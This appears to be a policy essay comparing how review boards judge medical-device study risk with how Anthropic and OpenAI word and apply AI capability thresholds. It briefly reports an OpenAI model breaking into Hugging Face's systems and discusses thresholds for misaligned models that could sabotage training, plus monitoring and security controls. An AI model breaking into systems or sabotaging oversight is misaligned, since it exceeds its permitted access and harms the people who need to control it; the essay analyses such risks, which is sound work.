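The survey probably overstates how much real boards disagree. Each chair answered alone and without a full study plan, and a board's discussion might moderate extreme views. Device boards also have the FDA's lists, which the chairs judging "minimal risk" lacked. But for a device on neither list, a board has to make the same kind of judgment without the comparison to daily life that helps define "minimal risk."

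### A fake device and three boards

In 2008 investigators from the GAO tested the boards. They invented a researcher with a forged medical licence, a device called Adhesiabloc that was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and a company whose only premises were a mailbox. The study plan involved pouring a litre of liquid into a woman's abdomen, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through*. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reported that the investigators based the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

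The device matched several examples on the FDA's significant-risk list, so a board that followed the guidance should have sent the study to the FDA. The investigators submitted it to three independent boards.

| Board | What it did | What its members or staff said |
|---|---|---|
| IRB 1 | asked for a simpler consent form, then approved the study 7–0 | the device was "probably very safe" |
| IRB 2 | asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned | the plan was "awful" and a "piece of junk" |
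| IRB 3 | asked for a diagram of the incisions, and voted unanimously against the plan | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

The investigators could not answer the questions from the second and third boards and withdrew.

The first board, Coast IRB, never considered whether the device carried significant risk, because the investigators falsely told it that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale as equivalent to one on the market. A cleared device is exempt from the device-study rules if researchers use it as its label directs. Coast therefore believed it had no need to consult the FDA's lists, and wrote in its minutes that "risk assessment is not required". A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance for the device.

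GAO looked for boards with light paperwork requirements, so its sample was more likely than a random one to include a careless board, and one approval out of three can't be read as a failure rate. Still, the boards saw much the same plan, and one thought it was probably very safe while another thought it was the riskiest it had seen. Coast was also not a marginal operation, since it had approved studies of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies.

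GAO also set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent in its plans, hoping to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. Because the research was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates, the fake board could have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency. Since July 2009, the FDA has required every board that reviews products under its rules to register, but registration alone would not have exposed the fake board. GAO had registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services through an online form. The department had three employees handling about 600 registrations and related applications a month, and its officials said they did not check whether the information was true.

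### Can a sponsor choose a lenient board?

A sponsor can choose which independent board reviews its study, and the board earns nothing from a sponsor that goes elsewhere. Critics worry that boards will therefore compete by reviewing studies leniently. According to BioWorld, Representative Bart Stupak said at the congressional hearing on GAO's test that the evidence suggested Coast was "more concerned with its financial bottom-line" than with patients' lives.

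Disagreement between boards makes the choice valuable even if no board is corrupt. In Shah's survey, 69 of the 180 chairs who gave an answer, or 38%, would have considered the drug study's risk low enough to approve. If boards disagreed that much about a device, and each decided independently, a sponsor willing to try three of them would find at least one that agreed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.38)³ ≈ 0.76.

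The sponsor doubles its chances without any board lowering its standards.

The device rules contain a partial defence. If a board rejects a sponsor's claim that the risk is not significant, the sponsor has five working days to report this to the FDA, which can then ask for an application. But the duty begins only when the board rules on the risk, so a sponsor that withdraws after hard questions from the board may have nothing to report.

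Coast responded that GAO had committed extensive mail and wire fraud to deceive it, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and that no real sponsor had ever defrauded it. It added that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. The first point has some merit, since review boards are not fraud investigators and none of the three boards questioned the forged licence. But Coast could have checked the claim of FDA clearance in minutes, and it approved the study without asking to see the animal tests that were supposed to show the device was safe. The second board received the same kind of paperwork and asked for those tests. A clean safety record is also weak evidence of how a board would treat a dangerous study, if most of the studies it receives are reasonable.

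The two boards that refused are the best evidence against the critics. They were also independent boards with the same commercial reasons to please a client, and a manager at one of them was worried enough about infection to raise the possibility of sepsis. Payment by sponsors gives boards a motive to be lenient, but it clearly does not make all of them lenient. Coast's mistake also led it to close and move its trials to other boards, after its chief executive had first promised to reopen with new staff, new procedures and a new name. A board that depends on its reputation has something to lose if someone finds out what it approved, which in this case took an undercover operation.

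### What happens when the answer is wrong

The FDA catches some studies that should have been submitted to it first, but this can take a long time. MassDevice's *FDA slams Sironis for running unapproved trial* quotes a warning letter to a California company that was testing an automated system for giving patients fluids. Sironis began a significant-risk study in November 2012 without applying to the FDA, and published results in a medical journal in December 2013. In its letter, the FDA cites records from August 2014 showing that 66 people had enrolled, so its objection came at least 21 months after the study began. The FDA told Sironis to stop its research until it had approval, and said that the company's failure to apply may have put participants at greater risk.

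Other letters concern studies that sponsors might honestly have thought exempt. *Recent Warning Letters from FDA About Medical Devices* (2017), by the law firm AGG, describes sponsors who combined two products, Socket Graft and OsseoConduct, each of which the FDA had already cleared. The FDA replied that combining them was a "significant change" and required an application. A sponsor may therefore have to interpret another vague term, "significant change", before it considers "significant risk".

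Warning letters cannot show how often boards get the answer wrong, because they cover only the cases that the FDA found. The agency is least likely to hear about a study that a board has wrongly passed as low-risk.

Courts have added little, mainly because hardly anyone has both a reason to sue and the information to do it. A sponsor that disagrees with its board can take the question to the FDA, and can ask for a hearing within the agency if the FDA turns it down. Sponsors have little incentive to sue the regulator that will later decide whether they can sell the device. Participants have more reason to object, but few would know that anyone had classified their study. If a device injures them, they can claim that the researchers were negligent or hid the risks, and a court can decide those claims without considering whether the study needed FDA approval.

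Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to review these decisions. The FDA will not normally reveal that an application for a device study exists until it approves the device for sale, unless the study is already public knowledge. An environmental group can read an agency's finding of no significant impact (FONSI) and sue over it, but outsiders cannot compile a similar record of decisions about device studies. Nor can a board facing a hard case look up how others decided a similar one.

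John Lantos, a professor of pediatrics at the University of Chicago, called boards' decisions about minimal risk "amateurish" and "idiosyncratic", according to MDedge's *IRBs oversight pediatric trials hamstrung*. He proposed special regional or national courts for research on children. If such courts published their reasons, boards would have precedents to follow, but sponsors would lose some of the confidentiality that now protects their plans from competitors.

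## What do AI capability thresholds say, and how has their wording changed?

AI companies revise their thresholds far more often than the FDA updates its list of example devices, which it last did in 2006. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated AI research in three different ways, and in August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its whole framework. Some of Anthropic's edits only made a threshold clearer, while others changed which models it covers. The company's labels for the edits do not reliably distinguish the two kinds.

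### The current thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in November. It has four capability thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers new ones. A third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage, for instance by interfering with the training of their successors. The fourth covers AI that automates research, above all AI research.

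OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" capability before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, and sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. The top tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical level described in OpenAI's September 2026 post, *Path to Astra*. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High level for AI research, which a model reaches if it has as much impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer.

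| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Word: known weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices |
| Word: new weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists | enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat without human intervention |
| Word: cyberattack | no threshold | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations"; at the top tier, attacks on well-defended targets without human guidance |
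| Word: AI research | replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" | a mid-career engineer's worth of help for every researcher |
| Decider | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Evidence | tests and a reasoned argument, with no fixed list of tests | tests with preset scores, then a "holistic judgment" |
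| Reviewer | the board and a trust; outside experts for some reports | a committee of the board |
| Consequence | the safeguards that Anthropic plans for each threshold | no release at High, and no unprotected development at Critical |

OpenAI writes that its tiers quantify what models can do, but the tiers contain almost no numbers. "Meaningful", "substantial" and "many" (as in "many hardened real-world critical systems") leave as much to judgment as Anthropic's "significantly". OpenAI gives examples for each tier, as the FDA does for devices. For instance, a model in the middle tier for weapons gives advice similar to a conversation with an expert and can troubleshoot failed steps. But these examples are further descriptions that someone has to interpret, unlike the FDA's, which are real products that a review board can look up.

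Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic states no baseline for measuring help with known weapons, so whoever applies that threshold has to choose one. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, while OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021.

The size of the harm varies even more. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons starts at events comparable to Covid-19. OpenAI's lower figures don't necessarily make it the more cautious company, because it wrote them into a document designed to satisfy the law and says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" for its own promises and deals with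 legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

The largest difference between Anthropic's thresholds and OpenAI's is that Anthropic has none for cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission "odd, even now". He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone would not be catastrophic enough, but thinks a company has to deal with the risk in practice. The omission matters because cyberattack was the first area in which OpenAI rated a model, Astra, as Critical, and the same ability would not by itself cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds.

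Both companies have also stopped letting test scores decide whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, a preset score shows only that a model *may* have reached one. Staff then consider expert opinion, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests, and judge on the "totality of available evidence". This resembles the approach in *TSC*, a US securities case in which the Supreme Court considered the "total mix" of information. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, which makes its practice stricter than its wording.

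### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. An OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests had suggested that Astra might have reached Critical for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds that OpenAI had imagined in a document mostly dating from 2023. Outside organisations are to take part in the rewrite.

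OpenAI had revised the framework once before, in April 2025. AI Lab Watch noted then that the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical threshold. The threshold had been in place for years, but the response was still largely undefined a little over a year before a model came close to crossing it. A vague response gives a company as much freedom as a vague threshold, because the company can accept that a model has crossed the threshold and still choose how much to do about it.

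OpenAI changed its practice without waiting for the new text. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI now requires new monitoring during reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for all models "at Sol capability and above", and that this monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power. Sol is an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated High for cyberattack. This trigger is more like the FDA's lists than the framework's tiers are, because staff can run the same tests on Sol and a new model and compare the results, although they still have to decide which tests count.

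In September OpenAI was still applying the existing Critical threshold, and it does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026.

### From fixed intervals to "significantly more capable"

Anthropic's early policies had numerical triggers for testing. The 2023 version set a three-month interval between rounds of evaluation. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the trigger to a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both increases it fourfold.

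This kind of trigger adjusts to the pace of progress without anyone rewriting it. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a developer would pass the fourfold mark after log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If growth sped up to 81-fold a year, it would do so in less than four months.

Numerical requirements also made failures visible. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the policy's "6x buffer", a safety margin, measured in effective compute, between the model under test and a dangerous one. Anthropic admitted that it could not predict this margin confidently with its methods and had relied on rough predictions.

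These admissions support both sides of the argument about rules and standards. A three-day delay harmed nobody, and Anthropic said that its staff had used the time to do better tests. It also said that the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often instead of well. The buffer was a worse problem because it set a precise number that nobody knew how to measure. But Anthropic could report these failures only because the policy had fixed the numbers in advance, whereas a company that promises to act when a model is "significantly more capable" will hardly ever have to report a short delay.

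That phrase entered the policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the policy keeps one fixed interval. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a newly released model only if "we determine" that the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish if it determines that the risks of sabotage or automated research "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed, and it has 30 days from that determination to do so. As with the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, the deadline runs from the company's own determination, but Anthropic's text for these updates does not forbid unreasonable delay in making it.

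Anthropic has also changed which earlier models it compares a new model with. In February 2026, these were the models in the most recent risk report. By July, they were all models whose risks Anthropic had publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. Suppose a risk report covers model A. Anthropic then releases model B, with a system card that analyses its risks, and later model C. If C is far ahead of A but only slightly ahead of B, the February wording required a new analysis and the July wording does not. NEPA's old regulations addressed such a series of small steps by requiring agencies to add up their effects. Anthropic would still have to cover C in its next regular report, at most six months after the last, which limits the gap.

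### Which edits changed what the policy catches

| Version | Edit | Anthropic's description | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An AI's ability to survive and copy itself without help leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | "more flexible and nuanced" | catches less |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for weapons help to state programmes with moderate resources | "clarifies" | catches more |
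| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop theft by sophisticated insiders | "minor revision" | same models, weaker safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threshold for automating entry-level AI research removed, threshold for sabotage added | "comprehensive rewrite" | catches different models |
| 3.1, April 2026 | New definition of doubled progress | "mostly clarificatory" | wider in some ways, narrower in others |
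| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons | to "better track the threat model" | wider in some ways, narrower in others |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Extra condition for doubled progress | a response to "further issues" | catches less |

Anthropic described edits as clarifications both when they strengthened its policy and when they weakened it. The March 2025 edit that "clarifies" the thresholds added a new one. The May 2025 revision is harder to call minor, because it reduced what that security standard had to achieve in the same month that Anthropic first activated it. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people bypassing a public model's safeguards. That may well be right, but it is a reason to change the promise and does not clarify what the promise meant.

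Some edits did not change the substance of a threshold. The wording for known weapons is identical in February and July 2026. The sabotage threshold was renamed from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but its definition stayed the same.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but largely moved the main duty Anthropic had described for it to a new threshold for sabotage. That duty was to set out the risk that a model pursues goals of its own and explain the company's precautions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate such research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". A model reaches the sabotage threshold as soon as sabotage is "plausible", so it is easier to cross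 than the old threshold, which Anthropic could no longer apply with confidence.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the pace at which AI systems improve overall or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and explained the difference with an example in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

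In the example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81. Doubled progress is therefore an 81-fold gain in a single year, and not the 18-fold gain that "double" might suggest. In general, if effective scale normally grows by a factor of *B* each year, the threshold is

*B* × *B* = *B*².

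Doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of this 81-fold gain. If AI tools let researchers make two years of algorithmic progress in one, algorithms would improve 9-fold while computing power tripled as usual, for a total gain of 27-fold. Reaching 81-fold with the same growth in computing power would require algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress in one.

The choice between the two readings thus had a large effect. Anthropic presented the edit on its website as a clarification, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes". The April text added another way to cross the threshold, for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also made the threshold easier to cross by letting Anthropic count progress that it "observe[s] or expect[s]". It replaced the February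 baseline, the actual pace in 2018–2024, with the pace that Anthropic would expect now if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Someone has to estimate that pace because nobody can observe it.

In July Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The hypothetical cases below show the effect. They assume that both the fastest past pace and the pace from 2018 to 2024 were ninefold a year, and that automated research explains any speed-up.

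| Yearly gain with AI's help | Estimated gain without it | February wording | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81× | 9× | crossed | crossed | crossed |
| 27× | 9× | depends on the reading | not crossed | not crossed |
| 9× | 3× | depends on the reading | crossed, read literally | not crossed |

In the last case, progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI has kept it at the old pace. Anthropic explained in July that it would not count this, because progress may continue at a steady rate if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic also used to ask whether the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, and now asks whether it "seems likely" to. The Supreme Court made a similar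 change in *TSC* when it replaced "might" with "would".

Anthropic's explanation makes sense if the only danger is runaway progress. But the safeguards it plans for this threshold include detailed logs of AI development and searches for "concerning behavior" by its own AI systems. These safeguards matter whenever AI does a large share of the research, even if the pace of progress is steady. A company in the last row of the table would depend heavily on AI and still fall below the threshold.

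This changed what the threshold covers, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists it under the heading of an "updated threshold". Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the narrower wording took effect. In November, Cotra (2026) concluded from the evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had already been passed. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic announced a few days later that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic could say this without observing doubled progress because it had added the word "expect" to the threshold in April.

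### The new threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. The current wording covers AI that can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish.

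Footnotes make several of these terms more concrete. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. A "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The damage need only be comparable to Covid-19's.

The revision therefore lowered the required damage and raised the required help. Consider two invented models:

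- One model saves a weapons team months of work on a pathogen far worse than Covid-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist for the hardest step. The old wording probably caught this model, since the help is significant. The new wording does not, because the model has not replaced the specialist.
- Another model does replace the specialist, but only for pathogens about as damaging as Covid-19. The new wording catches it and the old wording did not.

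It is hard to say which group of models is larger, so the edit can't simply be called a weakening or a strengthening. The new wording is easier to test in one respect, because an evaluator can check whether a team with the model completes the steps that normally stop teams without a specialist, while "significantly help" doesn't specify how much help is enough. But the new wording could also trigger precautions too late, since a model that can do nine-tenths of a specialist's work doesn't meet the threshold, even though the next release might.

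### "Significantly redacted"

Anthropic removes some passages from its published risk reports to protect trade secrets, privacy and public safety or to comply with the law. Its policy requires a full review by at least one outside organisation if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers "highly capable" models. Redactions are significant if they omit information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk, so that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the report. Anthropic has used this definition since February 2026.

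The wording closely follows the Supreme Court's definition of materiality, with a safety researcher in place of the investor. Anthropic uses the legal term elsewhere in the policy, where it asks outside reviewers to comment on "materiality", meaning whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the report. Choosing an expert avoids a long dispute in securities law over whether the reasonable investor is a professional or an amateur, which courts have never settled. But Anthropic's definition has a second condition that a plain materiality test lacks. Anthropic could remove a fact that every safety researcher would find important, and the report would still not be significantly redacted if the remaining text let readers assess its conclusions.

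Who decides also differs. In *TSC*, the Court left such "delicate assessments" to a jury. Under Anthropic's policy, a report is significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, judges that it is. This makes it somewhat harder for executives to avoid a review. Anthropic also points out that many employees see the full report and can object if the public version leaves out too much. In February this group was all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has been at least 200 people, because Anthropic thought some information too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company.

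Outside review is compulsory only if the report also covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. When Anthropic narrowed that threshold in July, it also narrowed the conditions for compulsory review, without changing the definition of "significantly redacted".

Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based the decision on future models and had written a day earlier that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no existing model has, its next risk report may not cover any "highly capable" model. The policy does not settle whether a heavily redacted report would then need an outside review, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

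## What did AI companies decide when models came near a threshold?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to apply vague threshold wording to models whose test results were inconclusive. In their first two major decisions, each company switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its model was below the threshold, although it had not shown that the model was over it. Such "cannot rule out" decisions make uncertainty a reason to act. NEPA's old regulations similarly counted uncertain effects in favour of a full environmental study.

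### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic began preparing stronger safeguards before it had a model that needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, its newest model at the time, did not require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The company built them anyway because it expected its next models to be more likely to reach the threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, under the lower ASL-2.

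Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that in internal tests Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. He did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, but called it "close enough that we can't rule it out" in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic provisionally applied a stricter safety level than ASL-2, and could return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need it.

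Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. It had described the abilities that would take a model beyond ASL-3, but it later acknowledged that it had left the ASL-4 safeguards largely undefined. If the tests had not ruled out ASL-4, the company would have had to decide which safeguards to use as well as whether to use them.

The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also restricted the traffic leaving its network to make the model's weights harder to steal, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biology classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed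 this in August 2026. The danger may have been small, since a company can identify its contractors more easily than anonymous users. Still, after being cautious about whether the threshold applied, Anthropic did not notice for eleven months that part of the promised response was missing.

In July 2025, OpenAI gave a "High" rating for biological risk to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with that rating. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

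ChatGPT Agent did about as well as earlier OpenAI models on the company's tests for dangerous abilities, so a jump in test scores does not explain its new rating. OpenAI had warned in June that its models were approaching the threshold. ChatGPT Agent also reached more users than the research preview it grew out of, and it could run commands in a terminal. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the month after ChatGPT Agent, it explained the same rating in almost the same words.

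In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, recommends that other developers copy OpenAI's practice of rating a system High without definitive evidence. Before OpenAI decided to do this, it could argue that its models were safe because they were not capable enough to help a weapons maker. Afterwards, its safety argument depended on whether the safeguards worked.

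### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about a different threshold, AI R&D-4, which covered automating entry-level AI research. The company dropped this threshold later that month. Crossing it would have required an "affirmative case" about the risks from misaligned goals (goals a model's developers did not intend).

Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but conceded that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. That much doubt might have been enough for Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed under the approach it took with Opus 4.

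Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it still did part of what crossing the threshold would have required. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its decision about the threshold. A federal agency can do much the same under NEPA by writing a full environmental impact statement when it isn't sure that a project's effects are significant. The classification then matters less, because the study exists either way.

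Anthropic had already done a practice assessment of the models it had deployed by summer 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from these models acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

METR also reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, which Anthropic let it read unredacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. Anthropic revised the report, and METR (2026) published a second review of the version it received on 3 March.

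The reviewers were less satisfied with a related argument in Anthropic's first full risk report, which the company published after rewriting its policy that month. The report rated the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR objected to the reasoning but did not claim that the risk was high. Anthropic again prepared changes, which METR (2026) covered in an updated review in May.

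By autumn METR had far better access, and Anthropic supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR still reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

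By then Anthropic's threshold was AI that doubles the rate of progress, which falls in the middle of that range. The answer also depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Call the earlier pace 1 and take two invented cases:

- The pace is now 2, and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.4, so AI has multiplied it by 2 / 1.4 ≈ 1.4, which is short of doubling.
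- The pace is now 3, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would again be 1.4, so AI has multiplied it by 3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1, and the model is over the threshold.

Both cases fit METR's findings, so these did not settle the question before Anthropic announced later that month that it had met the threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this difficulty the "zone of ambiguity". Its main example is biology, where its models now pass most of the quick tests, but those tests can't establish whether the risk is low or high.

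A laboratory trial is more direct because participants have to do the work, not just answer questions about it. Anthropic describes the trial it supported in a single sentence, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which appeared the same month, gives the design and results of a large one. The researchers divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks in producing a virus from genetic material: growing cells, copying DNA and making the virus.

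| Result | AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who stayed for the whole study | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, with a success rate 0.79 times that of the group without AI. Because there were only nine successes in total, this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them, so a policymaker could not use this result to determine whether AI "significantly helps".

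The cell-growing result favours AI, but it is weaker than it looks. It leaves out 25 people who did not stay for the whole study, and when the researchers counted everyone, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also compared several tasks. Suppose that AI made no difference to any of five independent tasks. The chance that at least one would still produce a result this strong (*p* = 0.025) is

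1 − (1 − 0.025)⁵ ≈ 0.12.

However, AI users did better on four of the five tasks, so the models may have provided a moderate benefit. Overall, the trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists. If so, the companies may have taken precautions in 2025 earlier than they needed to.

The trial also illustrates the delay Anthropic complained of. It tested models from mid-2025, but its results appeared in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A developer in this position has to guess how far the results apply to its newest model.

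Later evidence seems to have worried Anthropic more. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had strong biological safeguards because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei was defending the company's record against a critic, so his remark is weaker evidence than published results would be.

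Anthropic could act on its doubts about biological risk because the safeguards were practical to adopt. In February 2026 it reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but it did not expect to be able to do the same at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that can't rule out a danger will readily add filters to a product, but it is much less likely to halt development for years.

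The ambiguity also weakened the case Anthropic had hoped to make to other companies and governments. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the test results would help persuade them to act. Uncertain results were enough for Anthropic to take its own precautions, but they gave competitors little reason to accept burdens of their own. The company listed this among its reasons for separating its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry.

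### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for cyberattack capability for the first time. The release of that model, GPT-5.3-Codex, led to a dispute over whether the company had followed its own framework. In August, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra had reached the top level, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out.

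The decision was up to OpenAI's leadership. In July, the company had dissolved the preparedness team that had been responsible for the framework, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI kept working on Astra but sorted activities by whether they met its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

| 2026 | Paused or held back | Continued or resumed |
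|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra activities that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra activities that did, under monitoring |
| 18 August | the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, and many Astra and cyber projects | smaller training runs and tests, with safety research first in line to move to the secure systems |
| 28 August | some smaller experimental runs | the large run |

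OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The threshold was only part of the reason for these measures. OpenAI said in September that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The company might have done much of this without a Critical threshold, though the tighter controls on Astra came directly from the 7 August decision.

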